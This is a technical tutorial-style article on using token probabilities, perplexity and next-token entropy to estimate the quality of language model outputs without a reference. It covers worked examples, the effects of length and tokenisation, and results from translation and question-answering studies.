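# Token probability and entropy as signals of the quality of language model outputs

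## Language model probabilities and judging text without a reference

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots and translation systems write by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece at a time. The program computes these probabilities anyway as it writes, and saving them takes almost no extra resources, so many researchers and engineers also use them to estimate how good an output is when they have no correct answer to compare it with. The two quantities they use most are the probability of the text that the model wrote and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over everything the model could have written. How well either one tracks quality depends on the task and on how quality is defined.

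### Tokens and the next-token distribution

The unit a language model reads and writes is the token, a word or a piece of one. The fixed list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and it is long: Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, cite one from OpenAI with 199,997 entries. Given a prompt and whatever text it has already produced, the model computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

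$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as large.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Scotland?" and the model answers "It is Edinburgh." The probabilities below are invented for the example.

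| Step | Text so far | Token chosen | Probability | Main rivals | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | It | 0.20 | The (0.55), Edinburgh (0.15) | −1.609 |
| 2 | It | is | 0.90 | 's (0.08) | −0.105 |
| 3 | It is | Edinburgh | 0.95 | Glasgow (0.02) | −0.051 |
| 4 | It is Edinburgh | full stop | 0.90 | comma (0.06) | −0.105 |
| 5 | It is Edinburgh. | marker that ends the text | 0.80 | The (0.05) | −0.223 |

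The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole answer. For an input $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the sequence probability. The formula is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each token's probability is conditioned on everything before it. Here the product is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.123, so a model sampling from these distributions would produce this exact answer about one time in eight.

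In practice people work with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of the last column, about −2.09, and one can see what each token contributed. More than three quarters of the total comes from the first token, where the main alternatives were other ways of starting the same answer. Logarithms also keep very small probabilities from being rounded to zero. A text of 1,100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a sequence probability of $2^{-1100}$, which is too small for the standard double-precision format, but its log-probability is about −762, which the format can easily store. The sum still grows more negative with every added token, and any score for whole outputs has to deal with this.

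### What training rewards

The probabilities come from training on text that people wrote. At each position in a document, the model computes a next-token distribution, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the token the author wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, called the cross-entropy. If a context appeared 1,000 times in the data and was followed by "The" in 550 of those cases, the average loss in that context would be lowest when the model gave "The" a probability of 0.55.

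The training target is what people write next. True statements get high probability insofar as people write true statements in that context, and common mistakes can get high probability for the same reason. Each document also provides only one continuation as the target. When a model trains on a sentence and its translation, the loss treats every other good translation as wrong, and the model can learn only from other examples that those wordings are acceptable. Developers usually train the base model further to follow instructions or earn rewards, which moves its distribution away from the frequencies in human text.

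### How a distribution becomes a text

Herbold and Lemmerich picture all possible outputs as a tree in which each branch is a token with its probability. With 199,997 branches at each step, two steps already give about 40 billion paths, so no one can list every output, and a decoding method has to choose which paths to follow. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. In the example, it would have started with "The" and perhaps produced "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." Beam search keeps a small number of partial texts, extends each one, and keeps the most probable results. It can therefore find some texts that start with a less likely token but are more probable overall.

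Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, often after excluding the least likely tokens. Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio between the probabilities of "The" and "It" in the first row rises from 2.75 to about 7.6. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that, for the study of uncertainty, changing the temperature amounts to using a different language model. Two scores for the same text are therefore comparable only if they were computed at the same temperature.

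### What counts as a good output

Translation quality includes adequacy, which is whether the translation carries the meaning of the source, and fluency, which is whether it reads as well-formed text in the target language. A translation can be fluent but inadequate. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is faultless, but "we" has become "I" and "Italian" has become "Spanish", and the paper's illustration scores the translation at 25%. Human scores depend on the protocol used. In the 2025 evaluation campaign at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, raters judged most language pairs on a slider from 0% to 100%, where 33% meant "flawed" and 66% meant "good". For two pairs they instead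 marked individual errors, with five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

Summaries are usually judged on faithfulness, meaning that the source supports everything in the summary, and coverage, meaning that the summary includes what matters. A summary consisting of one accurate but trivial sentence would be faithful but cover almost nothing. Answers to questions come closest to being simply right or wrong. But long answers can mix true and false statements, so Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, score individual claims as well as whole outputs.

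During development, researchers can compare an output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. In use there is normally no reference, because someone who already had a good translation would not ask for one. Evaluation campaigns can also lack references, as when Lavie and colleagues had none for two of their 16 language pairs. Predicting the quality of an output without a reference is called quality estimation, and a method that needs no reference is called reference-free.

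Quality estimates are useful for making decisions. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, describe using them to mark doubtful words for a human editor and to choose among the outputs of several translation systems. Vashurin and colleagues emphasise abstention, where a system withholds an uncertain answer and passes the case to a person, for instance in healthcare. A score used to choose among five translations of one sentence only has to rank those five correctly, but a score used to decide which of ten thousand answers a person should check has to be comparable across different questions, some of which have many good answers and some only one. For a user to rely on a displayed score of "80%", about 80% of the answers given that score must also be correct, a property called calibration.

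### Likely, sure and good

The likelihood of a text under a model, the model's certainty, and the quality of the text are distinct but easily confused. Sequence probability measures the likelihood of one particular text. Certainty is a property of the whole distribution, and one can measure it before the model has picked anything. Herbold and Lemmerich separate likelihood from certainty and note that a probability alone leaves out the other outcomes. For example, when a token has probability 0.49, one other token may also have probability 0.49, or the remaining probability may be scattered over thousands of tokens, which is a very different spread for the same likelihood.

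The third row of the table shows the opposite case. The distribution is highly concentrated, with a probability of 0.95 on "Edinburgh". If random sampling still picked "Glasgow", the answer would be improbable even though the entropy at that step was low. The entropy would be the same for either answer, because it is calculated from the whole distribution.

Neither token probability nor entropy measures whether a statement is true. A model whose training data repeated an error often enough could give that error a probability of 0.95. Using these quantities to judge quality therefore needs an argument, or at least evidence. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that a more confident decoder produces a better translation, and then test that assumption. It is somewhat plausible, because a model that has learned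 from mostly competent text should give little probability to garbled output, and its distribution should often be flatter where the training data gave little guidance. But Fomicheva and colleagues also list reasons to doubt it. Softmax probabilities tend to be too high, and they can be high even for predictions far from anything in the training data. Neural translation systems can also produce fluent sentences that differ in meaning from the original.

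Another problem is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with variation in wording, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. This is why "It" got only 0.20 in the first row of the table, although nothing about Scotland was in doubt.

### From speech recognition to language models

The idea is older than neural language models. Speech recognisers output some word even when they receive one outside their vocabulary or a voice over background music, so engineers wanted to know when to distrust the output. At the end of the 1990s, Williams and Renals addressed this in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates*, using a recogniser whose neural network estimated the probability of each speech sound in each short slice of audio. From these probabilities they computed a log-probability for every recognised word,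 the same value divided by the word's duration, and the average entropy per slice. All three closely resemble scores now used for language models.

Williams and Renals then measured how often each score ranked a correctly recognised word above a wrongly recognised one, where guessing gives 50%. The duration-normalised log-probability scored 69% and entropy 61% on dictated business news, and 75% and 66% on radio and television news. Entropy's weaker results did not surprise them, because its value does not depend on which word the recogniser output. Entropy scored 80% on the dictated news when they removed the vocabulary and had the system output individual sounds instead of words. They argued that unclear audio, which entropy detects, causes more of the errors in that setting.

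Translation researchers took up the subject a few years later. According to Ueffing and Ney, Gandrabur and Foster did the first such study for statistical translation, the dominant approach before neural networks, in 2003, and a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University followed the same year. In *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) found it unclear what counts as a correct translation, a problem that had largely not arisen in speech recognition, so they proposed several definitions.

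The statistical systems also lacked ready-made probabilities. They searched for the best translation using scores that did not sum to one, so Ueffing and Ney had to normalise the scores over a list or graph of candidate translations. In the simplest version of their method, the confidence in a word is the total probability of all candidates with that word in the same position, and the program marks the word as correct if the total passes a threshold. A neural model does not need this extra step, because its softmax produces a probability distribution for each token. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) called these probabilities an "obvious candidate" for confidence scores, but warned that they are unreliable for single words if the model is poorly calibrated. It also found that confidence estimation had received almost no attention since the field moved to neural models. Fomicheva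 and colleagues published their test the following year.

### The alternatives

Scores from the model's own probabilities compete with several other methods, most of which take more resources. One method is to train a separate model on human ratings. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, fine-tuned a model with 12 billion parameters on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Ratings by mostly non-expert judges exist for nearly 50 language pairs, but error annotations by professional translators exist for only seven. A language model can also act as judge. Lavie and colleagues found that strong language model judges were the best at identifying which translation system was better overall, but were worse than older reference-based metrics on individual segments. A user can also ask the model for its confidence in words or numbers, an approach that *The Consistency Hypothesis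 in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls verbalized. This takes little computation, but the reply is itself generated text. Another method is to sample many answers to the same question. In the simple form that *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines, confidence is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. If seven out of ten samples are "Edinburgh", confidence is 0.7, but the model has to generate ten answers. Stated confidence and sampling both work when a provider exposes only the text. Where the probabilities are available, the scores computed from them take little computation and, Vashurin and colleagues report, often perform about as well as more demanding methods.

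## Turning token probabilities into a score for a whole output

A model that writes a 40-token answer leaves behind 40 token probabilities, and anyone who wants to rank answers or withhold the doubtful ones has to reduce them to one number. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability. Most other scores start from the log-probability of each token, $\ell_t = \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. For an output of $T$ tokens, the common ones are the total log-probability, the mean log-probability and perplexity,

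$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \qquad \bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\bar{\ell}}$$

and the lowest token probability and the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities,

$$p_{\min} = \min_t e^{\ell_t} \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\ell_t - \bar{\ell})^2}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so the two measures rank outputs in the same order. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were on average as improbable as picks from four equally likely options. Terminology varies between papers. "Maximum sequence probability" usually means the probability of the sequence the decoder produced, even if a more probable one exists, and some authors use "perplexity" for the negative mean log-probability itself.

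Suppose output A has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and output B has six tokens, each with probability 0.9.

| Score | Output A | Output B | Better output by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.648 | 0.531 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −0.145 | −0.105 | B |
| Perplexity | 1.156 | 1.111 | B |
| Lowest token probability | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| Standard deviation | 0.056 | 0 | B |

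The sequence probability is how often the model would write exactly this text if we sampled from it many times, which is about 65 times in 100 for A and 53 for B. The mean measures how predictable a typical token was, and B's tokens were slightly more predictable than A's. The lowest probability reflects only the most uncertain choice in the text, and the standard deviation measures how unevenly the uncertainty is spread. The scores in the table can rank A and B differently because they measure different properties. To judge which output is better, we still have to find out which of these properties goes with quality on the task at hand.

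### What an average hides

Fomicheva and colleagues had professional translators rate Estonian–English machine translations from 0 to 100. One translation received 62 and another received 1, but their mean log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the far worse translation scored slightly higher. The individual token probabilities were very different. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones, and these offset each other in the average. A low-quality Estonian–English output printed in the paper shows how this can happen. For a sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika, the system wrote "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." Words like "is", "a" and "and" are easy to predict in almost any sentence, and enough of them can offset several low-probability words.

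Fomicheva and colleagues proposed using the standard deviation to catch this pattern. They illustrate it with two sequences of word probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9 in one and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. Both have the same mean probability, a baseline score that *CoT-UQ* (2025) also defines. Their mean log-probabilities differ (−1.20 and −0.69) because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. In a longer text, a single improbable token has less effect on the mean log-probability. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05 have a mean log-probability of −0.159, close to the −0.163 of twenty tokens at 0.85. The total log-probabilities are also close, since the two texts have the same length. The lowest token probability does separate them (0.05 against 0.85), as does the standard deviation of the log-probabilities (0.65 against 0).

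The standard deviation and the lowest token probability can also mislead. A text whose tokens are all equally improbable has a standard deviation of zero, which would make it look ideal. The lowest probability depends on a single token, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. In the answer "It is Edinburgh", the lowest probability is 0.20, for "It" rather than the name of the city.

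*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested a family of scores that includes the lowest token probability. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger model takes over when the small model's answer has a low confidence score. Each score in the family is a quantile of the output's token probabilities. Quantile 0 is the lowest probability, and quantile 0.8 is the value that 80% of the tokens fall below. On French–English translation, the lowest probability was good at identifying outputs with repeated phrases or markers for unknown characters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, quantile 0.8 did much better than the lowest probability. No single quantile was best across the 17 datasets. A small network trained to combine the quantiles was the most consistent, but training it requires examples of known quality.

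### Why length distorts both the total and the mean

The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most one, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred. A threshold on this product will therefore reject long outputs even when every token in them was highly probable.

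Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of length, because tokens are not equally predictable at every position. Gupta and colleagues found that average token probability is lowest at the start of an output and rises with position. Suppose the first token has probability 0.20, like "It" in the Edinburgh answer, and every later token has 0.95. A five-token output then has a sequence probability of 0.163 and a mean log-probability of −0.363. For a 20-token output, the figures are 0.075 and −0.129. Although neither output is assumed to be better, the sequence probability favours the short one, and the mean favours the long one because it averages the same improbable first token with more high-probability tokens.

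The same thing happened in the French–English cascade. Deferring on the total sent mostly long outputs to the larger model, and deferring on the mean sent too many short ones. Some penalty for length was justified, since the longest outputs often repeated themselves. An ideal rule, based on the measured quality of both models' translations, also deferred longer outputs, but only moderately. On this dataset, the total did 2.8% better than deferring at random and the mean did 1.0% worse. The order was reversed on TriviaQA, where the total did 13.1% worse than random and the mean did 3.6% better.

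One compromise is to divide the total by $T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 (which gives the total) and 1 (which gives the mean). *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy improved when the correct option was the shorter one and fell when it was the longer one, so the average gain was small or negative. A fixed exponent shifts the length bias regardless of which direction would help on a given task.

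In several comparisons outside translation, the total, uncorrected for length, has done better than the mean. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scored the final answers of systems in which several language model agents discuss a problem, using five benchmarks that covered mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge. It reports AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. The total reached 62.7% and the mean 58.5% with Llama 4 Scout, compared with 61.5% and 53.5% with GPT-4o mini. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) covered question answering, code and writing under constraints, and found length normalisation harmful in practically every setting except the detection of scrambled inputs.

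Part of the total's advantage may come from length itself, since hard questions tend to get longer answers. In question-answering tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, token count alone was among the three best scores more often than perplexity was. But length probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the total still did well when Vashurin and colleagues sorted outputs in their LM-Polygraph benchmark into seven groups by length, which reduces the variation in length within each group. They measured the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is how much average quality rises when the least certain outputs are discarded, on a scale where random order gives 0 and perfect order gives 1. The total matched or beat the mean in six of the seven groups. The largest gap was 0.54 against 0.41, for outputs of 86 to 138 characters.

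### Subtracting the usual effect of length

Another approach is to measure how a score normally changes with length and then remove that change. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) first measured this change in three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B). They used eight sets of translations into English, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They tested EuroLLM only on the translations. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to 2,000 outputs, predicting the score from length. The table gives the range of slopes on their normalised scales. Surprisal is the negative of log-probability, so a positive slope in the first two columns means that longer outputs look less certain.

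| Task | Total surprisal | Mean surprisal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 to 0.63 | −0.18 to 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.17 |
| Summarisation | 0.05 to 0.14 | −0.30 to −0.26 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| School mathematics | 0.32 to 0.42 | about −0.10 | −0.28 to −0.19 |

Mean surprisal overcorrects on all three tasks, and for summaries it is more biased than the total. The average entropy per step has the same downward trend as mean surprisal.

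They conclude that translation quality hardly depends on length, because the length of a translation mostly follows that of the source sentence. Their tables are less clear-cut. They measured quality with three neural metrics, and 45 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and metric show a statistically significant trend, though most of the slopes are small and they point in both directions. It is probably fair to call quality roughly flat across lengths, but the metrics may themselves be somewhat sensitive to length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found a length bias in a metric of the MetricX type, one of the families used here, and reduced it by training the metric to predict errors per unit of length.

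The correction uses the fitted line. If $u(y)$ is the uncertainty score of an output and $|y|$ its length, the new score is the residual, the part that length does not predict:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta \qquad u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

In the example with the uncertain first token, the five-token output had a total surprisal of 1.81 and the 20-token output had 2.58. Suppose the fitted line predicts a total surprisal of 1 plus 0.1 per token. The short output is then 0.31 above its prediction of 1.5, and the long one is 0.42 below its prediction of 3. The long output now counts as more certain because it is less surprising than outputs of its length usually are. Fitting the line requires only a sample of the model's outputs, with no quality ratings.

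For summaries and mathematics, removing the whole length trend would discard useful information, because longer summaries scored slightly better and longer solutions were more often wrong. For these tasks, the method fits a second line, $\hat{q}(y) = \delta|y| + \gamma$, which predicts quality from length, and uses $u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$ as the score. In mathematics, $\hat{q}$ falls with length, so subtracting it makes long solutions look less certain again. This step requires outputs of known quality, and it makes sense only if uncertainty and quality are on comparable scales.

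On translation, the correction raised the PRR of total surprisal by an average of 0.09 when COMET or XCOMET measured quality and by 0.18 with MetricX. The PRR of mean surprisal rose by an average of 0.05 with COMET or XCOMET and by 0.02 with MetricX. The gains varied widely between datasets. With Llama and COMET, the PRR of total surprisal rose from 0.19 to 0.47 on Finnish–English. Mean surprisal had almost no length trend there, and its PRR stayed at 0.52. On one Russian–English set, the PRR of mean surprisal rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The best score after correction was usually the average entropy per step, whose PRR rose by 0.08 with COMET. On Finnish–English with XCOMET, however, the best corrected score was slightly worse than the best uncorrected one for all three models.

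On school mathematics, the correction improved the mean's performance by 0.09 but did not improve the total's. Longer solutions were more often wrong. The total already gave them lower certainty, so it needed little correction, whereas the mean gave them higher certainty. This is consistent with the total's good results on reasoning problems elsewhere. On summaries, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.03.

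A straight line is a crude model of how length affects a score, but second- and third-degree curves did not consistently improve on it. The method mainly requires the user to know beforehand whether length is related to quality on the task, and to choose the formula accordingly.

### Why per-token averages do not compare across models

All these formulas measure length in tokens, so the length of a text depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 0.5, but one cuts it into five tokens and the other into ten. Their mean log-probabilities are −0.139 and −0.069, so the second model looks twice as confident about the sentence.

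The average log-probability of a text also depends on how the tokeniser splits it. If a rare name is a single token with probability 0.1, it contributes a log-probability of −2.30. If the tokeniser splits the name into three pieces, the first may have probability 0.1 and the other two nearly 1, because the first piece makes the rest easy to predict. The average over the name is then about −0.77. More generally, *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) shows that the entropy per token grows as a tokeniser merges characters into larger units.

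*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses untrained models to show that mean surprisal per token depends on vocabulary size. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so its mean surprisal is about $\log V$ on any text. This is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 12.2 for one of 200,000, so the model with the smaller vocabulary appears better even though neither has learned anything.

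The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores the text, since this number does not depend on the tokeniser:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(y \mid x)}{\text{number of bytes in } y}$$

*zip2zip* (2025) uses the equivalent byte-level perplexity, which is ordinary perplexity raised to the power $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the average number of bytes per token. Both models get the same score under this measure in the example of the sentence split into tokens in two ways.

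Bits per byte still depends on the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo applied it to untrained models and found that a larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and that the two effects do not cancel. The vocabulary with the best score had about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 117,000 on Russian and 504 on Hindi. They also prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: giving its best score only to the true distribution, giving identical predictions identical scores, and giving all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte lacks the third. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that comparing scores across languages is also difficult because the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another.

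*Ask a Local* (2025) compares several models' perplexities word by word to find made-up passages in answers. To make the perplexities comparable, it rescales each model's values so that those for the words of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The question is a suitable reference because all the models read the same one and nobody suspects it of being made up. The rescaling leaves out the first few tokens of the question because their perplexity is often high.

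You can ignore most of this when ranking one model's outputs in one language. It matters when someone applies one model's confidence threshold to another model, or uses the same threshold for English and for a language that the tokeniser splits into many small pieces.

### Weighting tokens and scoring parts of a text

The Estonian example suggests giving content words more weight than function words. TokenSAR, a score that Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, introduced, does this by deleting each token in turn and having a second model judge how similar the shortened text is to the original. The relevance of a token is one minus that similarity, and the score is the average surprisal weighted by relevance:

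$$R_t = 1 - \text{similarity}(y,\; y \text{ without } y_t) \qquad \text{TokenSAR} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t}{\sum_k R_k}\,(-\ell_t)$$

TokenSAR weights each word's surprisal by the word's relevance, which a second model measures by comparing the question and answer with and without that word. In an example from "Shifting Attention to Relevance", the question asks for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the model answers "density of an object". Suppose the four words have surprisals of 0.2, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain mean is 0.6, mostly because of the word "of". If the relevance weights are 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, the TokenSAR score is about 0.27, and the answer looks much more certain.

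Weighting tokens by importance is sensible, but the measured benefit is small. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on two question-answering datasets, using five sampled answers per question. TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, only slightly above the plain total at 0.675, while the length-normalised score had 0.644. In the LM-Polygraph results, TokenSAR and perplexity differ by at most 0.01 PRR in each of the seven length groups. Ielanskyi and colleagues found weighting by importance counterproductive in most settings. Since the weights add up to one, TokenSAR is still an average, and it may share the weaknesses of other averages. It also has to run the second model once for every token.

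A simpler way to keep irrelevant tokens out of the score is to score only the part of the text that matters. For a word that the tokeniser has split, the chain rule gives the probability of the whole word as the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For a factual claim, LM-Polygraph multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that express it. If $C$ is the set of their positions,

$$P_C = \prod_{t \in C} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

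In the Edinburgh answer, the name alone has a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.123 for the whole text. The name's probability is much closer to what a reader wants to know. The mean, perplexity and entropy can also be computed over only the tokens in a claim. Methods that compare several sampled answers are harder to apply to a single claim, because another sample may not contain it. Token probabilities therefore have an advantage when, for example, only two dates in a long biography are doubtful.

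Scoring a claim by the product of its token probabilities requires first identifying the claims and matching them to tokens, and LM-Polygraph relies on GPT-4 for much of this work. The product also depends on how the claim is worded, an effect that a variant called claim-conditioned probability tries to remove. Earlier mistakes can also raise the scores of later ones. If a biography gives the wrong profession in its first sentence, a made-up award in that profession can be a very likely continuation, which gives that claim a high score.

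## What the entropy of the next-token distribution adds

Most of the scores above start from the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy instead summarises the whole next-token distribution in one number. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, given the prompt and the text so far, the token entropy and its mean over an output of $T$ tokens are

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v) \qquad \bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

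Token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, which is the average of all tokens' surprisals weighted by their probabilities. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. (Natural logarithms, as in the earlier tables, give values 0.693 times as large.) Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally probable, which for a vocabulary of 199,997 tokens means 17.6 bits. Two to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of options, so 3 bits corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

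### The spread of the options and the token chosen

Entropy and surprisal can differ in either direction, as these invented cases show.

| Next-token distribution | Probability of the token written | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and one rival at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and fifty rivals at 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.82 |
| 0.9 and one rival at 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
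| 0.9 and one rival at 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

The written token has the same probability in the top two rows, so any score based only on the probability of the written token is the same for both steps. The entropies differ, corresponding to about 2 and 14 effective options. If the options are city names, the probability is split mainly between two cities in the first row, while in the second the model favours one city and spreads the remaining probability over many others. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the sampler drew, as with "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow" earlier, so it is still 0.47 bits in the last row even though the drawn token is a poor choice.

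This matters when judging a particular text. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared mean surprisal with mean entropy on translations from ensembles of ten models. They replaced the most uncertain translations with references and measured how fast quality rose, using BLEU, which counts word overlap with a reference. Mean surprisal had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.46 on English–German and 0.39 on English–French, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for mean entropy. Surprisal also did better on speech recognition, as Williams and Renals had found in the 1990s, but by a smaller margin (0.66 against 0.61 on clean recordings of read books).

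Malinin and Gales explain that entropy relates to the chance of an error at a position, and surprisal to the chance that the chosen token is an error. They attribute the wider gap in translation to the many acceptable alternatives at each step, which raise the entropy without making the chosen word worse. However, BLEU is a crude measure of quality, and mean entropy was usually the best score on translation after the length correction of Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues.

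The entropy of the model's distribution may also have little to do with how uncertain the outcome is. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die. The model answered "4" every time, with an average entropy of 0.28 bits, or 0.45 bits when the prompt specified a fair die. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits.

### Why the two agree on average for sampled text

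Suppose a model samples at temperature 1 and can draw any token in its vocabulary. Before each draw, the expected surprisal of the next token is the sum of every token's probability times its surprisal, which is the entropy at that step. Adding up the steps and averaging over all the texts the model might write gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\right]$$

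An output's total surprisal and the sum of the entropies at each step have the same average over sampled outputs, but they can differ widely for a single output. The difference reflects whether the sampler drew likelier or less likely tokens than usual. For example, suppose a model either answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 and stops, or starts with "No" and then adds "sorry" or "unfortunately" with equal probability. The total surprisal is 0.15 bits for "Yes" and 4.32 bits for either version of "No", while the entropies add up to 0.47 bits for "Yes" and 1.47 bits for "No". (The end-of-text token is certain here, so it adds nothing to either total.) Weighted by how often each answer occurs, both totals average 0.57 bits.

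The equality does not hold under greedy decoding, because the most probable token has the lowest surprisal of any token, and the lowest value cannot exceed the average. The total surprisal of a greedy output is therefore never more than the sum of its token entropies. In the example, greedy decoding always produces "Yes", with a surprisal of 0.15 bits and an entropy of 0.47 bits. The last row of the table cannot occur under greedy decoding, so one of entropy's weaknesses does not apply. The second row can still occur, and in that case entropy reflects how the probability is spread over the alternatives, which surprisal does not.

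### The entropy over whole outputs

Token entropy describes one step. One can also treat every complete text as a possible outcome and ask how widely the model spreads its probability over all of them. This is the sequence entropy, which many papers call predictive entropy:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

There are far too many possible texts for anyone to compute this sum directly. Malinin and Gales describe two ways to estimate it from $S$ sampled outputs $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$. Leaving out a division by length, they are

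$$\hat{H}_{\text{surprisal}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log_2 P(y^{(s)} \mid x) \qquad \hat{H}_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} H_t^{(s)}$$

Both are Monte Carlo estimates, which average over a random sample instead of all possible outputs. Both approach the sequence entropy as the sample grows, because of the equality in the previous subsection. In the yes-or-no example, the sequence entropy is 0.57 bits. A single sample gives either 0.15 or 4.32 bits when averaging surprisal, and either 0.47 or 1.47 bits when averaging token entropies. The entropy-based estimate is less noisy because it averages exactly over the possible tokens at each step, so only the preceding text depends on the sample. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate the entropy of a stretch of upcoming text, and finds that two to four sampled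 continuations give a stable value.

Malinin and Gales divide each sample's total by its length so that long and short outputs are comparable. After this division, the two estimates agree exactly in the limit only if all the outputs have the same length, though Malinin and Gales treat them as interchangeable there. In the example, "Yes" has one token and the other answers have two, so the averages after division differ, at 0.35 bits for surprisal and 0.50 bits for entropy.

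They also adapt the estimates to beam search. Beam search finds each candidate only once, however probable it is, so the candidates need weights in proportion to their probabilities.

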